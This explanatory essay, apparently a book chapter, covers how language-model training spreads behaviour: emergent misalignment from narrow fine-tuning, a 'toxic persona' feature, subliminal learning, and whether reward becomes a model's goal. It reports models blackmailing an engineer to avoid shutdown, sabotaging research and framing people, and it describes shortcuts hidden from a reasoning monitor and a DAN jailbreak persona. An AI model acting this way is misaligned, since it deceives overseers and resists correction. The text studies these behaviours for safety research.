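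Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had undone GPT-4o's safety training by repeating the experiment on a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7% of this version's replies counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version, so the loss of safety training can't be the main explanation for the misalignment.

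A model can become misaligned without copying malice from its training text. A language model prompted to be wrong had written the bad advice, and thousands of such answers could carry a lot of information about the character behind them. So Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. It wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. Each reward was a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer, but broad misalignment still appeared in many of the subject areas. Wang and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is easy to specify through training, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

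### A character the model already knew

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity. If h is the list of activities and v is a feature's direction, researchers can strengthen or weaken the feature by steering:

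h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

They named the most powerful one the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their written reasoning, the misaligned reasoning models sometimes mentioned a character, such as a "bad boy persona" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which people use in jailbreaks.

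A narrow dataset can have broad effects by strengthening a feature that many behaviors share. If one existing feature promotes recommending robbery, praising tyrants and giving dangerous medical advice, training can produce all three behaviors without teaching each separately. The tangent kernel between insecure code and a question about ruling the world can be large because the model's outputs in both cases depend on that feature.

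The change also seems to require little new information. A common fine-tuning method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight table. If a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the simplest correction, called rank-1, multiplies one column of numbers by one row, so it has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites experiments in which a single rank-1 correction caused emergent misalignment.

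A feature that researchers find only after fine-tuning could be a product of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, then comparing their effect with that of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

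The fine-tuning data contained insecure code, but much of what the model did afterwards came from pretraining. Anthropic's persona selection model is a general account of this kind, in which a language model can simulate a vast range of characters and the assistant users talk to is one of them.

If we treat training as inference about which character is speaking, we can see why a few bad examples might change the character so much. Suppose a helpful character would supply insecure code without a warning 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, two such answers raise them to 2.5 to 1. In the control experiment, where a student asks for insecure code for a class, both characters would provide it, so the answer barely changes the odds.

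The comparison fails when the training is reversed. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, and in some tests examples from unrelated subjects also worked. If gradient descent kept a running total of the evidence, 200 harmless examples could never outweigh 6,000 insecure ones. The quick recovery also suggests that the bad training had mostly changed which character the model played and had erased little of what it needed to behave well.

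### When it happens, and who can tell in advance

Wang and colleagues found several cases where the misalignment was weaker or took another form. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the fraction that were incorrect. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

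A developer who knows about these experiments should therefore expect trouble from training on thousands of uniformly harmful answers and much less from training on correct ones. But the developer can't predict from the training data which unrelated questions the model will answer badly, since the fine-tuning set doesn't include them.

A model contains some information, before any fine-tuning, about how narrow fine-tuning will affect its answers to other questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in the original models. From this activity alone, they could predict alignment scores on individual questions after fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions, as we would expect if the same features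 were involved in both.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This is modest evidence that broad misalignment doesn't depend on one particular path through training, though they tried this on only one narrow task. Other researchers have had some success by adding a term to the loss that penalises changes in the model's other outputs. So narrow solutions exist, but ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to produce them.

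Developers can also watch for problems during fine-tuning. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active before their test questions detected any misalignment. Monitoring a known feature can therefore give early warning, but if other training caused a different kind of harm, developers would first have to find the relevant feature. Tests of a model's outputs give even less assurance. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that models that are indistinguishable in tests can behave very differently after one harmless update.

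### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

Insecure code has some connection with harmful intent, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data have no visible connection with what the model learns. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers tell one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune another copy, the student, on those numbers. The student then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, and may even start a reply with "Purrfect!", although the data never mention cats.

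Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is hard to explain if the numbers contain a hidden message about cats, because another capable model should be able to read that message.

Their explanation includes a theorem about one small update, and we can derive a simple case of it from the tangent kernel K. Let t be a question about favourite animals and z a sequence of numbers. The teacher and student start with the same weights. One update of strength ε on t raises the teacher's output at t and also changes its output at z by ε × K(z, t).

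The student now trains to copy the teacher at z. Its error there is exactly that side effect, ε × K(z, t), so one update with learning rate η changes the student's output at t by

η × K(t, z) × ε × K(z, t) = ηε × K(t, z)²

The two kernels are equal because each is the same sum of products of slopes, so their product is a square. A square can't be negative, so the student's answer about animals either moves in the same direction as the teacher's or doesn't move. If K is negative, the teacher's output at z goes down, and training the student to match that drop still raises the student's output at t.

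In the linear model with two weights used earlier, t could be the input (0.6, 0.8) and z the input (1, 0), so K = 0.6. An update with ε = 0.1 that raises the teacher's output at t by 0.1 also raises its output at z by 0.06. A student that copies the new output at z, with η = 0.5, changes its first weight by 0.03. Its output at t rises by 0.018, nearly a fifth of the teacher's change, although the student never trained on t.

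The general theorem applies when the teacher takes its small step on any smooth loss and the student copies the teacher on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step can't increase the loss the teacher trained on. In most of the cases discussed so far, we could infer little about the finished model from a rule for one update, but here the rule guarantees an effect far from the training data.

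The guarantee requires both networks to start with the same weights and take steps small enough for the slopes to stay nearly constant. If the starting weights differ, the formula contains the teacher's kernel multiplied by the student's, and that product can be negative. The theorem also covers only the loss the teacher trained on, so the student may move away from the teacher on other inputs. In the linear example, the teacher's output at (1, −1) falls by 0.02, while the student's rises by 0.03.

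The theorem also gives the direction of the student's change but not its size. If K is close to zero, the change is too small to notice. The cat experiment doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because the teacher's obsession with cats came from a prompt, not a change to its weights, and the student trained for many updates on sampled numbers. The theorem therefore helps explain the result but doesn't prove that it had to happen.

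*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to the LoRA method of fine-tuning. It focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the paper is right, subliminal learning may be less dangerous under other methods, but the theorem could still be true, since it doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect.

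### Is reward a goal?

A model that says it loves cats or wants to rule the world may only be producing words that fit a character. It is harder to test whether training gives a system aims of its own. The best-known dispute about this is whether a model that learns to get more reward through reinforcement learning also wants reward.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejected this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He was writing about policy gradient methods, a family of learning rules that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest of them is

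w ← w + η × R × ∇log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, and R is the reward. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula requires the model to represent R, predict it or care about it.

Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish, bins and movements at the time, so the updates strengthen its habits of recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no reason to press it, because the updates never strengthened an interest in doing so. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to stop clearing up rubbish.

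Critics reply that training selects for reward over time, however the model earns it. No developer's reward matches the task perfectly, so if a system understands its situation well, a policy of doing whatever earns reward will tend to score higher than a policy of doing the task. Gradient descent searches for policies that score higher, so we should expect it to find this one. Its small steps don't prevent that, since networks trained this way have learned many things they did not represent at the start.

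Turner responds with the same analogy to evolution that Alexander used for next-word prediction. Evolution selected people for genetic success, but that didn't make genetic success their main goal. He also points out that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects gets just as much reward as one that seeks reward.

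This last point is right when the reward is perfect, so the interesting cases are those with an imperfect reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever a camera detects no rubbish on the floor. In 90 of 100 rooms, it has time to use the bin. In the other 10, it can get the reward only by pushing the rubbish under a rug. A robot that wants the rubbish in the bin gets 90 rewards, and one that wants reward gets 100, so training favours the reward seeker, as the critics say. But a robot with a habit of getting rubbish out of sight also gets 100, without needing a concept of reward.

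The selection argument therefore gives a good reason to expect systems that exploit mistakes in their reward, but it doesn't establish that they do so because they want reward. The motive would matter if someone put the reward button in the room, since the reward seeker would press it and the robot with the habit might not. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also argues that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes later, depending on what motivated it.

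Language models weaken part of Turner's argument. His robot had no thoughts about reward, so the updates had none to strengthen. A language model, however, is trained on a lot of text about AI systems and rewards before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted that this earlier training makes reward-seeking more likely than he first thought, though he still doesn't expect reward-seeking to become the main aim of such systems.

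### A penalty in the wrong place

The two positions can be hard to tell apart. Suppose developers want a model to stop taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, but they penalize the model only when its written reasoning mentions one. Before training, the model takes shortcuts on 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them. Afterwards it takes 35 and mentions 10. Someone who checked only the written reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds, but they fell by only an eighth.

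The selection argument predicts this kind of change. A shortcut still earns credit if the model doesn't mention it, so training favours not mentioning it. The developers' purpose affects the weights only through the penalty they apply.

The change would also fit Turner's account if the penalty weakened the habit of writing about shortcuts more than the habit of taking them. This could happen without the model wanting to avoid penalties or planning to deceive anyone, so its behaviour alone wouldn't show its aims.

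Such a penalty would also spoil some of the evidence in a model's written reasoning, where researchers often look for its motives. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the Google model of that name, quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors, to keep the reasoning informative. It also reproduces a passage in which Argon considers hijacking a compiler and decides against it because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That sounds more like concern about playing the villain in a familiar story than a calculation about reward, but it would be unwise to treat one such passage as a report of the model's real motive.

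### Advice that carried over

In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour spreads far beyond the training task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to make good behaviour spread. Earlier tests at Anthropic had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three similar tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

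They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The AI also behaved well in these answers, but it often explained why. The best version of this dataset reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger one to about 1%.

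In the most informative dataset, a user, not the AI, faced an ethical problem and asked for advice. The AI gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. So training a model to advise other people changed what it did when it had to act itself.

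The quality of the explanations was crucial. In the last step of data production, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no special training. This result fits Turner's view that the effect of training depends on which thoughts it strengthens as well as which actions. It's an imperfect test of his claim about reward, since most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

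They think Claude's original misbehaviour came largely from pretraining. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in the unfamiliar situation of using tools and acting by itself, it fell back on what stories had taught it about AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This resembles the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, except that here the training improved the model's behaviour.

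The same research contains a clear failure to generalise. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The selection argument predicts this too, because training on dilemmas similar to the tests selects for a model that passes them. That training also made the tests less useful for finding the remaining problems.

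The advice experiment therefore shows that good behaviour can spread, not that it usually does. Kutasov and colleagues tried many dataset variants and tested the trained models, rather than working out from the learning rule which dataset would succeed. They describe this trial and error as one of the most important parts of the work.
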